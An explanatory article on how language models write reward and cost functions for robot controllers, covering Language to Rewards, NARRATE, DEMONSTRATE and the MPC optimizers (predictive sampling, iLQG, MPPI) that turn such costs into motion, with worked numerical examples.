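# Language models that write reward and cost functions for robot controllers

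## Costs, optimizers and the language model's part

A robot controller is the program that turns what a robot senses into commands for its motors. Some controllers contain an optimizer, which searches for the movements that score best on a function written by engineers. The function scores behaviour with a single number. Since about 2023, researchers have been using large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to write that function. When a person types "stand up", the language model writes a scoring function for standing up, and the optimizer, not the language model, chooses the leg movements.

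The score can be written as a reward to maximize or as its negative, a cost to minimize. Control engineers mostly write costs, and machine-learning researchers mostly write rewards.

### A robot that must raise its body

A four-legged robot is crouching with its body 20 centimetres off the floor and should rise to 30. Its state is its physical condition at one moment: the height and tilt of its body, the angle of every joint, and how fast each of these is changing. An action is what the controller sends to the motors at that moment, such as twelve torques (twisting forces), one per joint. The robot then moves to a new state according to the laws of physics.

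A cost term combines a residual, a norm and a weight. For body height, the residual is the actual height minus the target. If the body is at 0.20 metres and the target is 0.30, the residual is −0.10 metres. The norm removes the sign, giving 0.10, and multiplying by a weight of, say, 10 gives a cost of 1.0. The cost falls to zero as the body reaches the target height.

A single term leaves a lot open, since the robot could reach the right height while leaning badly. So the cost usually adds several:

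cost = w₁ · |height − 0.30| + w₂ · |tilt| + w₃ · |effort|

The weights determine what the robot does when the terms conflict. Suppose that, ignoring effort, the robot can either reach 30 centimetres with a tilt of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) or stay level at 25 centimetres. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 1, the leaning posture has a cost of 0.2 and the level one has a cost of 0.5, so the robot leans. Raising w₂ to 5 increases the cost of leaning to 1.0, so the robot stays level at the lower height.

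Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, write the same thing in general form, as a reward:

R(s, a) = − Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ( rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ) )

Here s is the state, a the action, rᵢ the residual of term i, ψᵢ its target, nᵢ the norm and wᵢ a nonnegative weight. In their system, GPT-4 chose the targets and weights, and people wrote the residuals in advance.

The optimizer adds up the cost over a sequence of future steps rather than scoring a single instant, because a robot may have to shift its weight before it can rise. The length of this sequence is called the horizon. With steps of a hundredth of a second and a horizon of fifty steps, the total covers the next half second. Anything that happens later doesn't affect the chosen motion unless a term in the cost function accounts for it.

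A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action. A controller with a trained policy doesn't have to search for each movement while the robot is running, because the search took place during training.

### Why a target is easier to write than a torque

People tend to describe outcomes when they give instructions. Yu and colleagues contrast "robot standing up" with "applying 15 Nm to hip motor" (newton-metres, a unit of torque). Language models learn from text, which covers standing far more than the torque sequences of any particular machine. Torques also depend on the hardware, so a value that lifts a light robot may barely move a heavy one.

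A target height can also stay fixed for the whole movement, whereas the right torque changes many times a second with the robot's balance and with whatever its feet are touching. An optimizer with a physics model is well suited to computing those changes. Yu and Xia (2023) also stress, in their plain-language account *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, that rewards are modular. If the person adds "and lift a front paw", the language model can add a term for the paw and leave the rest unchanged.

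Yu and colleagues went further in 2023, writing that language models struggle to output low-level robot commands at all, but that claim is now dated. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) let language models choose every motion target on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated manipulation tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, a higher rate than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% with the same interface.

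Astra gave positions and orientations for the robot's hands, and ordinary software turned them into joint paths, so the model never set a torque. It succeeded in only 4% of trials on the precision tasks, and Zhang and colleagues describe one episode in which it missed an object moving past on a conveyor. The case for leaving motion to an optimizer is still fairly strong for balance, speed and contact, but it is now weak where a robot can move slowly and look again between moves.

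### Costs compared with other interfaces

A cost is one of several things that can stand between an instruction and a robot's motors.

| Interface | What "stand up" turns into | What produces the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct action | A hand position or joint command, then another after the next observation | The language model, one command at a time |
| Ready-made skill | A call to an existing "stand up" routine | Code or a network that somebody built earlier |
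| End-to-end policy | One input to a network, alongside camera images | The trained weights of that network |
| Cost | A target height, a target tilt and their weights | An optimizer |

Ready-made skills are dependable for the tasks they cover but of little use for anything else. If nobody has built a routine for standing on the hind legs, a language model can only try to assemble one from the routines it has. If the model writes a cost function instead, it only has to set a new target for the body's pitch, provided the optimizer can find a way to reach it.

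End-to-end policies have a different weakness. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) surveys vision-language-action models, which map images and instructions directly to motor commands. According to the survey, their competence is stored in frozen weights that "cannot be edited, audited, or recombined after training". A cost function is a few lines of text, so a person can read that the target is 0.30 metres and change it to 0.25.

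That legibility is useful but easy to overrate. In the leaning example above, anyone could read the weights 10 and 1, but few people would guess from them that the robot would lean. And if the cost is used to train a policy, the robot still runs a neural network, a point Jena and colleagues make about reward-writing systems in general.

In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI coding agents simulated robots and let each agent choose whether to control the robot directly, write a program to control it, or train a policy. The agents used direct control in 61% of the sampled attempts when the simulation paused while they were thinking, and used a program in 97% when it kept running.

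In one task, a soccer match, the agent had to control two humanoid robots joint by joint. In one version, the agents had a graphics processor, a reinforcement-learning library and an example of training. Of 20 attempts, 17 trained a policy and four won, all with trained policies. In the other version, the agents had none of these, wrote walking gaits by hand, and lost or drew all 20 matches. These counts leave out a further setting with full access to the simulator. This is a single task, and Wang and colleagues caution that the two versions differ in several ways. They also count any kind of planner or controller as a "program", with or without a written cost. Still, the pattern is consistent with the older argument that something other than the language model should compute motion that has to be fast.

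### Two routes from a cost to a motion

In model-predictive control (MPC), the optimizer works while the robot is running. It uses a model of the robot to plan a short sequence of actions with a low cost. The robot carries out the beginning of the plan, the controller reads the new state, and the optimizer plans again. If the language model writes a new cost function, the optimizer uses it in the next planning cycle. Yu and colleagues used MPC partly so that a person could watch the motion and correct it by typing another sentence.

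In reinforcement learning (RL), the optimizer runs before deployment, usually in simulation. Over a very large number of trials, it adjusts a policy to collect more reward. After training, only the policy goes onto the robot. The best-known example of a language model writing rewards for RL is Eureka (2023), in which GPT-4 writes reward code and revises it based on training statistics.

The difference matters most when the cost is wrong. Suppose the language model misplaces a decimal point and writes a target height of 3.0 metres. Under MPC, the robot starts acting on that number in the next planning cycle. The height term can never reach zero, but every extra centimetre lowers the cost, so the optimizer will straighten the legs fully, or make the robot jump if the other terms don't penalize that too heavily. Under RL, the same mistake produces a policy that leaps about in simulation, where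 an engineer can see the problem and discard the policy before the real robot moves. However, RL is slower to adapt, since a new instruction generally requires new training.

Both halves of this distinction have exceptions. An engineer can test an MPC cost in simulation first, but this gives up the quick response that made MPC attractive. A policy that passes every simulated test can still fail on a real robot.

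Du and Chan (2026) organize their survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, around this question of timing. They attribute the strongest guarantees to design-time uses, where a language model produces something offline and people verify it before deployment, and they put Eureka in this group. That seems generous for RL, because simulated trials test a neural network on only a sample of the situations it may meet. They give much less assurance than the formal verification available for software such as industrial control code.

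Their next category is supervisory use, where the language model resets a controller's parameters every few seconds or minutes and a fast inner loop keeps using the last values in between. An MPC cost written during operation fits this category. Du and Chan treat the language model's mistake as a disturbance, so that the parameters in use equal the ideal ones plus an error δ. If the controller responds smoothly to its parameters, the disturbance to its commands is at most a constant times the size of δ, and a loop that tolerates disturbances of that size stays stable. They present this as a design template, not a theorem. It relies heavily on the assumption that large errors are improbable, which is in doubt for a language model that can write 3.0 for 0.30.

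A language model's answer can have the right format and still lead to poor control. In *Learning to Probe LLM-Generated Controllers Online with Conformally Regularized Data Sampling* (2026), a language model supplies the cost weights for an MPC controller, and an answer counts as valid if it has the right number of weights, all finite and none negative. The paper groups valid answers that control the system badly with malformed ones as "control-relevant hallucinations". In the standing example, tilt weights of 1 and 5 would both pass the validity check.

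### Other jobs for language models in control

Writing cost functions is a fairly small part of what control engineers now do with language models. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field. Its list of direct uses includes tuning controllers, planning action sequences, building models from data and varying simulations. The list has no separate heading for writing cost functions. Candidate cost functions appear under symbolic reasoning, next to the formulas engineers use to prove stability, and Eureka appears under the exploration of designs.

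Controller tuning differs from writing reward or cost functions because the language model sets the numbers of a simple feedback rule directly, with no optimizer in between. The survey's example is a PID controller, which computes its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by its own gain. DeepSeek-R1 received a description of the system and a request for a rise time below one second and an overshoot below 20%. It returned gains of 10.25, 48.6 and 1.4, which met the rise-time requirement and gave an overshoot of roughly 20%, right at the limit.

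The other related approach reverses these roles, so people write the cost function and the language model proposes the movements. The model suggests several action sequences, a simulator scores each one, and the controller carries out the one with the lowest cost. A bad suggestion is usually rejected in favour of a better one, but a bad cost function isn't compared with alternatives, because the optimizer uses it to judge everything else.

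### From learned rewards to written ones

Researchers were turning language into rewards before today's language models existed. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on clips from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, with 6,870 descriptions by paid annotators. The network estimated whether a player's recent actions matched an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left", and gave small intermediate rewards when they did. Over 15 tasks, agents with these rewards completed about 60% more successful episodes for the same amount of practice. Goyal and colleagues designed the extra reward so that it could speed up learning without changing which policy was best. Later systems lack this protection because the language model's output defines what counts as best.

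*Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to MPC on a robot arm. A network turned a typed correction and an image of the scene into a map of costs over positions and speeds, which the system combined with the planner's existing costs. The planner alone failed 6.4% of the time. One correction repaired 81% of those failures, and a second raised the figure to 93%. However, the network had to be trained on sentences paired with demonstrations or finished cost maps, and the simulated training scenes used only four household objects.

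General-purpose language models removed the need for such data. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 as the reward function. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a review of the field, lists this as the first study to use a large language model for reward design. A user described the behaviour they wanted or gave a few examples. GPT-3 read a text account of each episode and answered whether it fitted, which gave a reward of 1 or 0. The tests used bargaining and matrix games, not robots. The trained agents matched the users' objectives 35% more accurately on average than the baselines.

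A language model used as a judge has to be queried throughout training. To save resources, Kwon and colleagues queried GPT-3 in batches for the simpler games and stored the answers. A simulated robot goes through far more states than a bargaining game does, and each one needs a score. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates models that supply reward values from models that write code to calculate them. The second kind only has to write the code once, and an optimizer can then run it as often as needed without querying the model again, which made the approach practical for robots.

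## Language to Rewards and fixed reward terms

In Language to Rewards, a system that Yu and colleagues built at Google DeepMind in 2023, GPT-4 picks reward terms from a list that engineers wrote for each robot and sets targets for those terms.

Yu and colleagues would ideally have let the language model write the whole reward function, but they found that it could not yet do this reliably, and that users could only correct its mistakes if they understood the code. That judgement was soon out of date, since GPT-4 was writing whole reward functions in Eureka a few months later.

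### From an instruction to reward code

The system uses GPT-4 twice for each instruction. In the first step, called the Motion Descriptor, GPT-4 fills in a template to turn the instruction into a description of a movement. Each line of the template covers one feature, such as the height of the torso, the direction the robot faces or how far a foot should leave the ground. GPT-4 fills each gap with a number or a choice from a short list, and it can omit the lines about individual feet.

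The prompt also gives the height of the robot's torso, which is about 0.3 metres when it stands on four feet and about 0.65 metres when it stands on two. Other rules tell GPT-4 to use as few lines as possible and to assume that the robot can do anything. This assumption presumably stops GPT-4 from replacing a hard request with an easier one, but it also means that no movement is checked for feasibility before it reaches the optimizer.

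GPT-4 then turns the description into a few lines of Python, in a step called the Reward Coder. For the four-legged robot, the prompt lists four functions, which set targets for the torso, set foot positions, set a stepping rhythm and run the plan. GPT-4 may not invent others. The prompt also includes an example answer, but its numbers don't correspond to any real task, so it shows GPT-4 only the format.

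One test instruction was to stand upright on the two back feet like a human. Yu and colleagues print three of GPT-4's responses, and all three set the same targets: a torso pitched up 90 degrees at a height of 0.65 metres, front paws also at 0.65 metres, and back paws on the floor.

The intermediate description is useful to people as well as to GPT-4. A user who can't read Python can still read the description and see, for example, that the robot is about to lift the wrong foot.

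### The terms and their weights

The reward is the weighted sum of residuals from the previous section. For these experiments, Yu and colleagues squared each residual, so as a cost the formula is:

cost = Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ²

Squaring penalizes large gaps much more heavily than small ones. If a foot is half as far from its target, the penalty from its term is a quarter as large.

The appendix gives these default weights for the four-legged robot:

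| What the term compares with its target | Default weight |
|---|---|
| Torso height | 1.0 |
| Torso pitch (nose up or down) | 0.6 |
| Torso roll (leaning sideways) | 0.1 |
| Heading | 0.3 |
| Position on the floor | 0.3 |
| Forward, sideways and turning speed | 0.1 each |
| Foot position, forward and sideways | 1 each, for every foot |
| Foot height | 2, for every foot |

Yu and colleagues chose the weights so that the terms would have roughly similar magnitudes. The general formula allows the language model to set the weights, but the functions in the published prompts have no argument for a weight. GPT-4 can change a target or switch a term off, which sets its weight to zero, but it can't make one term matter more than another. For example, if a person types "lift your paw, but above all keep your back level", GPT-4 can't give priority to keeping the back level.

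### Lifting the front right paw

Suppose a person types "lift the front right paw" and GPT-4 settles on a height of 0.1 metres. The reward code would look roughly like this:

```
set_torso_targets(0.3, 0, 0, (0, 0), None, 0, None)
set_feet_pos_parameters("front_right", 0.1, None, None)
execute_plan(2)
```

The torso should stay level at a height of 0.3 metres, in the same spot and with the same heading, while the paw goes up. Setting a term to "None" switches it off.

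At the start, the paw is on the floor and everything else is on target. The paw's residual is −0.1 and its weight is 2, so the cost is 2 × (−0.1)² = 0.02.

A four-legged robot usually has to shift its weight onto the other three legs before it can lift a paw. If this lowers the torso by 5 centimetres, the height term is 1 × 0.05² = 0.0025. With the paw up and the torso low, the total cost is an eighth of what it was, so the optimizer will lower the torso. The weights determined this result, although the person never mentioned the torso.

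The weights also affect how the robot leans. A sideways roll of 0.2 radians adds a penalty of 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, well below the 0.02 penalty for leaving the paw on the floor. The same angle of pitch adds 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024, which is more than 0.02. So the robot will lean sideways to free the paw, but if it could only free the paw by rocking back by the same angle, leaving it on the floor would give a lower total penalty.

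The squared term has little influence near the target. With the paw at 9 centimetres, the foot term adds a penalty of only 0.0002. If raising the paw the last centimetre meant lowering the torso by 2 centimetres, which would add a penalty of 0.0004, the optimizer would leave the paw at 9 centimetres.

Raising a target can also have some of the same effect as raising a weight. If the person says "higher" and GPT-4 raises the target to 0.2 metres, the penalty for a paw on the floor rises from 0.02 to 0.08, and the optimizer will allow a much worse posture to lift the paw.

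These figures cover only one instant of the horizon. They also measure the paw's height from the floor, as the prompt does, but the appendix describes foot positions as local to the robot. If the system measures height from the torso, crouching would also close part of the gap.

The balance between such terms can determine whether a real robot falls. In *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026), which involves no language model, researchers ran MPC on a Go2 quadruped and built its standing behaviour from the cost for trotting, with the target foot height set to zero. The robot fell when it had to stop from high speed. The penalty on stepping was too large and the penalties on tilt and height errors were too small, so the robot didn't take the extra step that would have steadied it. The researchers fixed this by changing the weights, which only an engineer could do in Language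 to Rewards.

### The 2023 experiments

Yu and colleagues tested the system on two simulated robots: a quadruped with 12 joints, and an arm whose 27 joints include those of its humanlike hand. There were 17 tasks. The quadruped's ranged from turning towards the sunrise to standing on two legs, and the arm's from touching an object to turning on a faucet. GPT-4 produced 10 responses for each task, and the optimizer ran each response 50 times.

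The system solved about 90% of the tasks. The main comparison, an earlier method called Code-as-Policies in which the language model writes a program that calls ready-made skills, solved about 50%. These are percentages of tasks, not of individual attempts. The accompanying curves show how many tasks each method can solve when it can write several programs per task and keep the best. A person who gives one instruction and gets one response should expect a somewhat lower success rate.

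The 50% also depends on which skills the researchers provided. GPT-4 could move the arm's palm to a position, open and close the hand, and look up where objects were. It could make the quadruped face a direction, walk, or set its joint angles. It did well at touching objects and at sitting down, a task nearly identical to an example in its prompt. A larger library would have raised the score but taken more work to build. The comparison therefore supports the narrower claim that a short list of reward terms covers more new movements than a short list of skills.

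When the reward was right, the optimizer succeeded nearly every time on most tasks. Results varied more for standing on two legs and setting a banana upright, which need fast or precise movement. A better language model wouldn't necessarily help with these tasks.

#### Leaving out the description

Yu and colleagues also removed the Motion Descriptor, so that GPT-4 wrote reward code directly from the instruction. This worked for some tasks but failed for those that needed more reasoning. For an instruction to open a drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for bringing the hand to the handle.

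The default weights show why the distance term matters. For the arm, the weight on moving a joint such as the drawer is 10, and the weight on the distance between two objects is 5. Suppose a closed drawer counts as 0 and an open one as 1. With only the drawer term, all the simulated movements the optimizer compares have a cost of 10 unless one happens to pull the drawer. If the distance term is added and the hand starts 40 centimetres from the handle, the cost begins at 10 + 5 × 0.4² = 10.8 and falls steadily as the hand approaches, so the optimizer favours movements that bring the hand into position to pull.

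The template probably prevents this mistake because its first line for the arm, which is required, describes where the palm should go. GPT-4 therefore has to specify a location before it writes anything about the drawer. Some of the improvement thus comes from human knowledge, written into the template, that a hand must reach an object before it can move it.

The same omission appears in the published responses for the faucet. Both samples generated without the description reward only the open valve, while both generated with it also reward moving the palm to the faucet handle.

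Yu and colleagues also tested prompts with most of the written rules deleted. Performance fell, and it fell more when they cut the rules for writing code than when they cut those for describing motion.

#### On a real arm

The real-robot tests used a mobile manipulator (an arm on a moving base) and covered pushing, grasping and opening a drawer. A vision model found each object in the camera image, and the system fitted a box around it and placed that box in the simulator. A printed marker gave the position of the table. The optimizer planned the arm's movements in the simulator, using an extra term to keep them slow, and the real arm carried out the plan.

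In ten attempts at each task, the arm picked up an apple 7 times, picked up a Rubik's cube 7 times, and opened a drawer 8 times. With so few attempts, these results show little more than that the arm usually succeeded.

The paper reports no trials on a real quadruped. According to a note in Google DeepMind's released code, *language to reward 2023*, the simulated robot used for the paper had unrealistically strong motors, and the moonwalk that a person got it to perform over several instructions isn't possible with the released model. The note is only about the moonwalk, but it's a reason to be a bit careful with the other two-legged results too.

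### What a fixed list can't express

The quadruped's list has 20 terms, counting each foot's terms separately. They cover where the body and feet are and how fast the body is moving. No term measures how hard the feet hit the floor, so if someone asks the robot to walk quietly, GPT-4 can only specify slower or lower steps, which may not be quieter.

Yu and colleagues name three limits of their system. Someone has to write a new template for each type of robot. Some motions, such as "walk gracefully", are hard to describe in words, and the researchers suggest that showing the system a video might work better. The system also doesn't support rewards that change over time.

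The fixed terms can express only some changes over time. A foot's target height can follow a repeating wave, which gives the robot a walking rhythm. But the torso has one target height for the whole plan, so GPT-4 can't write "crouch for one second, then jump" as a single reward. The person has to give a second instruction.

Recent systems for legged robots differ in how much the language model specifies. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), the model may return only three numbers, for forward, sideways and turning speed, and a trained walking policy does everything else. "Slowly" means 0.25 metres per second and "fast" means 0.35. This makes the robot very predictable but limits it to walking. *MimicAgent* (2026) instead turns a prompt into a trajectory for a quadruped. Unlike a fixed target, a trajectory can describe a movement over time.

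With a fixed list of terms, the language model also doesn't have to guess the numbers. In *Meta-Optimization and Program Search using Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025), the model selects from a set of available constraint functions and a separate optimizer tunes their parameters. The system then reports the outcome to the model, which can select again. This division seems sensible, because choosing "the paw should be up" requires interpreting language, while the choice of 0.1 metres depends mostly on the robot.

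### NARRATE: writing the objective and the constraints

Ismail, Arbues and colleagues (2024) argue in *NARRATE* that a fixed list of reward terms loses some of the flexibility that was the reason for using a language model. In their system, GPT-4 writes the mathematical expressions itself.

GPT-4 starts by splitting a command such as "stack all cubes on top of the blue one" into smaller steps. For each step, it writes an objective for the MPC optimizer to minimize, along with any constraints. One of the steps is to move above the blue cube without hitting the red and green ones. If p is the position of the gripper and d is the side of a cube, the problem is essentially:

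minimize ‖p − (p_blue + [0, 0, d])‖²

subject to ‖p − p_red‖ ≥ d/2 and ‖p − p_green‖ ≥ d/2

The objective pulls the gripper to a point one cube's height above the blue cube. The hard constraints rule out any plan that brings the gripper too close to the other cubes. Language to Rewards can't express these constraints because its distance term for the arm only draws things together, and it has no term for keeping them apart.

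A hard constraint still needs the right distance threshold. If the red cube has width d, a distance of d/2 from its centre is just enough to keep the centre of the gripper outside it. But if the gripper is carrying another cube of the same size, the centres of the two cubes must be d apart when they are side by side. The plan could therefore satisfy the d/2 constraint and still knock the red cube over.

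Ismail and colleagues ran each of six simulated tasks 50 times with GPT-4. They also tested a version without constraints, and their own implementation of Code-as-Policies:

| Task | Code-as-Policies | NARRATE without constraints | NARRATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack four cubes | 98% | 50% | 92% |
| Arrange cubes in an L | 10% | 24% | 58% |
| Build a pyramid | 16% | 32% | 76% |
| Clean a pan with a sponge | 22% | 64% | 62% |
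| Carry a wet sponge, two arms | 4% | 64% | 68% |
| Cook a steak, two arms | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Constraints helped most when the robot could knock something over. In stacking, collisions ended 48% of runs without constraints and 2% with them. In the steak task, two arms have to carry a frying pan by its two handles, and GPT-4 wrote a constraint that kept the grippers a constant distance apart. Without constraints, the arms never completed the task. Constraints made no real difference in cleaning the pan, but that task needed a target that changes with time to keep the sponge moving, which Yu and colleagues' system didn't support.

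Ready-made skills were still the best option for stacking, which is mostly picking things up and putting them down.

The table is good evidence for using constraints, but it doesn't show whether free-form mathematics works better than a fixed list of reward terms. Ismail and colleagues didn't run Language to Rewards on these tasks, and an engineer could quite easily add a "keep away from" constraint to a fixed list.

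On a real arm, with 10 attempts per task, the system succeeded 7 times at stacking, 7 at the L, 9 at the pyramid and 9 at cleaning. All three stacking failures were collisions. Ismail and colleagues attributed the extra collisions on the real arm to the cameras, whose estimates of a cube's position could be off by about a centimetre.

The paper acknowledges that nothing verifies the constraints GPT-4 writes, so safe execution isn't guaranteed. For partial protection, engineers added fixed constraints that keep the gripper above the table and limit its speed. Most failures came from the plan of steps rather than the mathematics, and performance was best when a human expert did the planning.

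Mower, Yu and colleagues, in *Optimal Control Synthesis from Natural Language*, give the language model still more to write. It produces the cost, the constraints and the equations that predict how the robot will move. They got working controllers for reaching among obstacles and for picking up and placing objects. This approach adds a new way to fail, because if the equations are wrong, the optimizer can find a plan that scores well but doesn't suit the real robot. People also make mistakes in this work. During development, the team forgot to include a check on the robot's maximum speed.

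### DEMONSTRATE: learning the weights from examples

NARRATE's prompt contains worked examples of objectives and constraints, which someone who understands optimal control has to write. In *DEMONSTRATE*, Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with NARRATE's, say this defeats the purpose of controlling a robot by language. They add that small changes to the prompt can greatly affect the success rate, and that there is no principled way to catch a bad answer before the robot moves.

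In their system, a language model still splits the command into steps, but it no longer writes any mathematics. A smaller model converts each step, such as "0.05 meters right of object one", into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the sentence. A neural network then turns the embedding into weights θ for a cost of this form:

cost = θᵀφ(x, u)

Here x is the state, u is the action and φ is a list of features chosen in advance. As in Language to Rewards, this is a weighted sum of fixed terms, but the weights come from demonstrations instead of an engineer's judgement.

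The network learns by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost from behaviour. Given recordings of a task done well, the method searches for weights under which the recorded actions are close to optimal.

The system infers the constraints from what the demonstrator avoided. It simulates random actions and keeps those with a lower cost-function value than the demonstration. A good demonstrator would have taken these actions if they had been allowed, so each one must break some constraint. The system then looks for a boundary that separates all the demonstrations from all of these actions.

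This takes a fair amount of data. Rickenbach and colleagues used 1,800 demonstrations, 20 for each of 90 sub-tasks. An existing controller supplied them in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary user could teach the robot by hand.

Over 50 simulated runs per task, the system succeeded in 88% of runs at stacking, 60% at the L, 80% at the pyramid and 94% at wiping the pan. The first three figures are close to NARRATE's. Learned costs probably explain little of the rise in wiping success from NARRATE's 62%. Planning failures accounted for 34% of NARRATE's wiping runs and 2% of the new system's, even though a language model does the planning in both. NARRATE's command was also different. It was to clean the pan with the sponge, while the new system's was to grab the sponge and use circular movements, which already includes part of the plan.

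Rickenbach and colleagues attribute errors in 6% of the stacking runs to imprecise learned costs or constraints, which can leave a block slightly off-centre and bring down the tower.

The system's ability to refuse a task may be the more useful advance. Before it acts on a step, it tries to rebuild the step's embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings from the demonstrations. If that takes large coefficients, the step is unlike anything the system has learned, and the language model has to plan again. After five failed tries, the system declines the task. The calculation ignores any part of the new embedding that has nothing in common with the old ones, so a completely unfamiliar sentence could produce small coefficients and pass. In the published examples, the test did catch a step with a distance far beyond the demonstrated range and a step that referred back to the previous one.

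One test used commands to open a drawer by a specific distance. The demonstrations covered sideways movements of 4 to 12 centimetres. The robot opened the drawer by 5.8 centimetres when the command was 5, and by 8.9 when the command was 10. The system rejected the command to open it by 15 centimetres.

The refusal is reasonable, but the errors of around a centimetre are a step back from Language to Rewards, where GPT-4 copies a number from the instruction into the code and the optimizer aims for exactly that value. The newer system embeds the number together with the rest of the sentence, and the network has to recover it from the embedding. Rickenbach and colleagues suggest processing numbers separately from words, which would make the distance an explicit target again.

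## How an online optimizer turns a cost into motion

In *Language to Rewards*, Yu and colleagues send GPT-4's reward code to MuJoCo MPC, a free program that plans robot movements with the physics simulator MuJoCo. *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the program as a tool for researchers, who could drag a slider to change a weight and watch the simulated robot respond. Yu and colleagues kept its cost formula, the weighted sum of residuals. Howell and colleagues had also suggested adding a "high-level agent" that would act by setting the cost function, and GPT-4 filled that role a year later in *Language to Rewards*, which shares several authors with the earlier paper.

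### One planning cycle

Suppose the four-legged robot is lifting its front right paw. The controller goes through the same steps many times a second:

1. It measures the robot's current state.
2. It takes the plan left over from the last cycle and makes altered copies of it.
3. It simulates each copy from the current state to the end of the horizon. Each simulated run is a rollout.
4. It adds up the cost of each rollout.
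5. It uses the costs to form a new plan.
6. The robot carries out the beginning of that plan, and the cycle starts again.

Engineers call reusing the old plan warm-starting. It matters because each cycle has time for only a small improvement. According to Howell and colleagues, it usually makes no sense to take more than one optimization step before measuring the robot again, because the problem has changed by then. They describe this as "more like surfing than mountain climbing". The optimizer only has to stay close to a good plan as the robot moves.

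One process keeps sending the robot the action that the latest plan gives for that moment, while another works on the next plan. In the simulated examples from 2022, each update took between 1 and 20 milliseconds. MuJoCo could simulate a humanoid about 4,000 times faster than real time on one processor thread, so a half-second rollout took an eighth of a millisecond, and one thread could run about 80 of them in ten milliseconds.

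A slow computer makes a robot move worse. On slower machines, the simulated quadruped often struggled to climb a steep slope. The researchers could slow down the simulation to give the optimizer more time, which isn't possible with a real robot.

### Random samples or slopes

Predictive sampling is about the simplest way to form a new plan. The optimizer makes copies of the old plan, adds random noise to each, simulates them along with the original, and keeps whichever has the lowest cost. To shrink the search, it describes a plan by its values at a few points in time and joins them with a curve, which also makes the motion smoother. Howell and colleagues included the method as a baseline and were surprised by how well it competed with more elaborate ones.

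MuJoCo MPC also offers iLQG (iterative linear quadratic Gaussian), which uses slopes instead of random guesses. It simulates the current plan and calculates how a small change to each action would affect the later states and the cost. Then it works backwards from the end of the horizon to find a correction for every action. The new action at each moment is:

u = ū + K(x − x̄) + αk

Here ū is the old action, k is the correction and α is the step size. The optimizer tries several values of α in parallel and keeps the best. The middle term compares the robot's actual state x with the planned state x̄, so the plan includes a response to small disturbances.

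Slopes are much less useful when a robot has to touch something. In the drawer example, if the cost has no term for the distance to the handle, moving the hand a millimetre closer doesn't change the cost, so the slope is zero and iLQG has no direction to follow. A random sample may still pull the drawer and get a lower cost.

The slope of the cost changes abruptly once the hand touches the handle. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization* (Esteban, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such problems as often "highly nonconvex and nonsmooth", meaning the cost has separate valleys and sharp edges.

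Yu and colleagues used predictive sampling for the arm. They used iLQG for the quadruped, where it gave smoother and more accurate movements. A walking robot also makes and breaks contact, but while its feet are on the ground, a slightly different torque usually produces a slightly different posture, so the slopes are informative.

This rule of thumb has exceptions. In *A Tactile-Informed Bi-Level Framework with Complementary Motion-Contact Planning and Tracking* (2025), Jiang, Yu and colleagues used a relative of iLQG to turn objects in a real robot hand. Methods of this kind soften the contact model to get usable slopes, which introduces errors such as forces that act before two surfaces meet. Jiang and colleagues added a faster controller that corrects the fingers using touch sensors. They also argue that sampling produces actions that vary a lot from one plan to the next, and that it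 is sensitive to differences between the simulator and the real world.

### MPPI and the scale of the cost

MPPI averages the sampled plans instead of picking one. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used it to race a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps. The controller typically sampled 1,200 rollouts of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second.

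Each rollout k gets a share of the average according to its total cost Sₖ:

shareₖ = exp(−(Sₖ − ρ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−(Sⱼ − ρ)/λ)

Here ρ is the lowest cost among the rollouts and λ is the temperature. When λ is low, the best rollout gets nearly all the weight, and as λ rises, the weights of good and bad rollouts become almost equal.

If three rollouts have costs of 10, 12 and 20 and the temperature is 2, the exponentials exp(−(cost − lowest cost)/temperature) are 1, 0.37 and 0.007. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. If the rollouts begin with torques of 10, 4 and −20 newton-metres at one joint, the robot applies the weighted average, about 8.2 newton-metres.

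Now suppose the language model multiplies every weight in the cost by ten. The ratios between the terms are the same and so is the ranking of the rollouts, but the motion changes:

| Rollout costs | Shares at temperature 2 | Torque applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.2, 2 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 10, 12, 20 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 | 8.2 |
| 100, 120, 200 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 | 10.0 |

In the bottom row, one random sample determines the motion. Williams and colleagues warn that when most rollouts have a share of practically zero, the optimizer jumps between solutions instead of settling. In the top row, a poor rollout cancels most of the effect of the good ones.

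A language model that writes weights for MPPI with a fixed temperature has to get the overall scale right as well as the ratios. An instruction such as "keep your back level" gives some guidance on the ratios but none on the scale. Subtracting ρ stops the computer from rounding every exponential down to zero, but it doesn't correct the scale, because multiplying every weight by ten still makes the gaps between the costs ten times larger.

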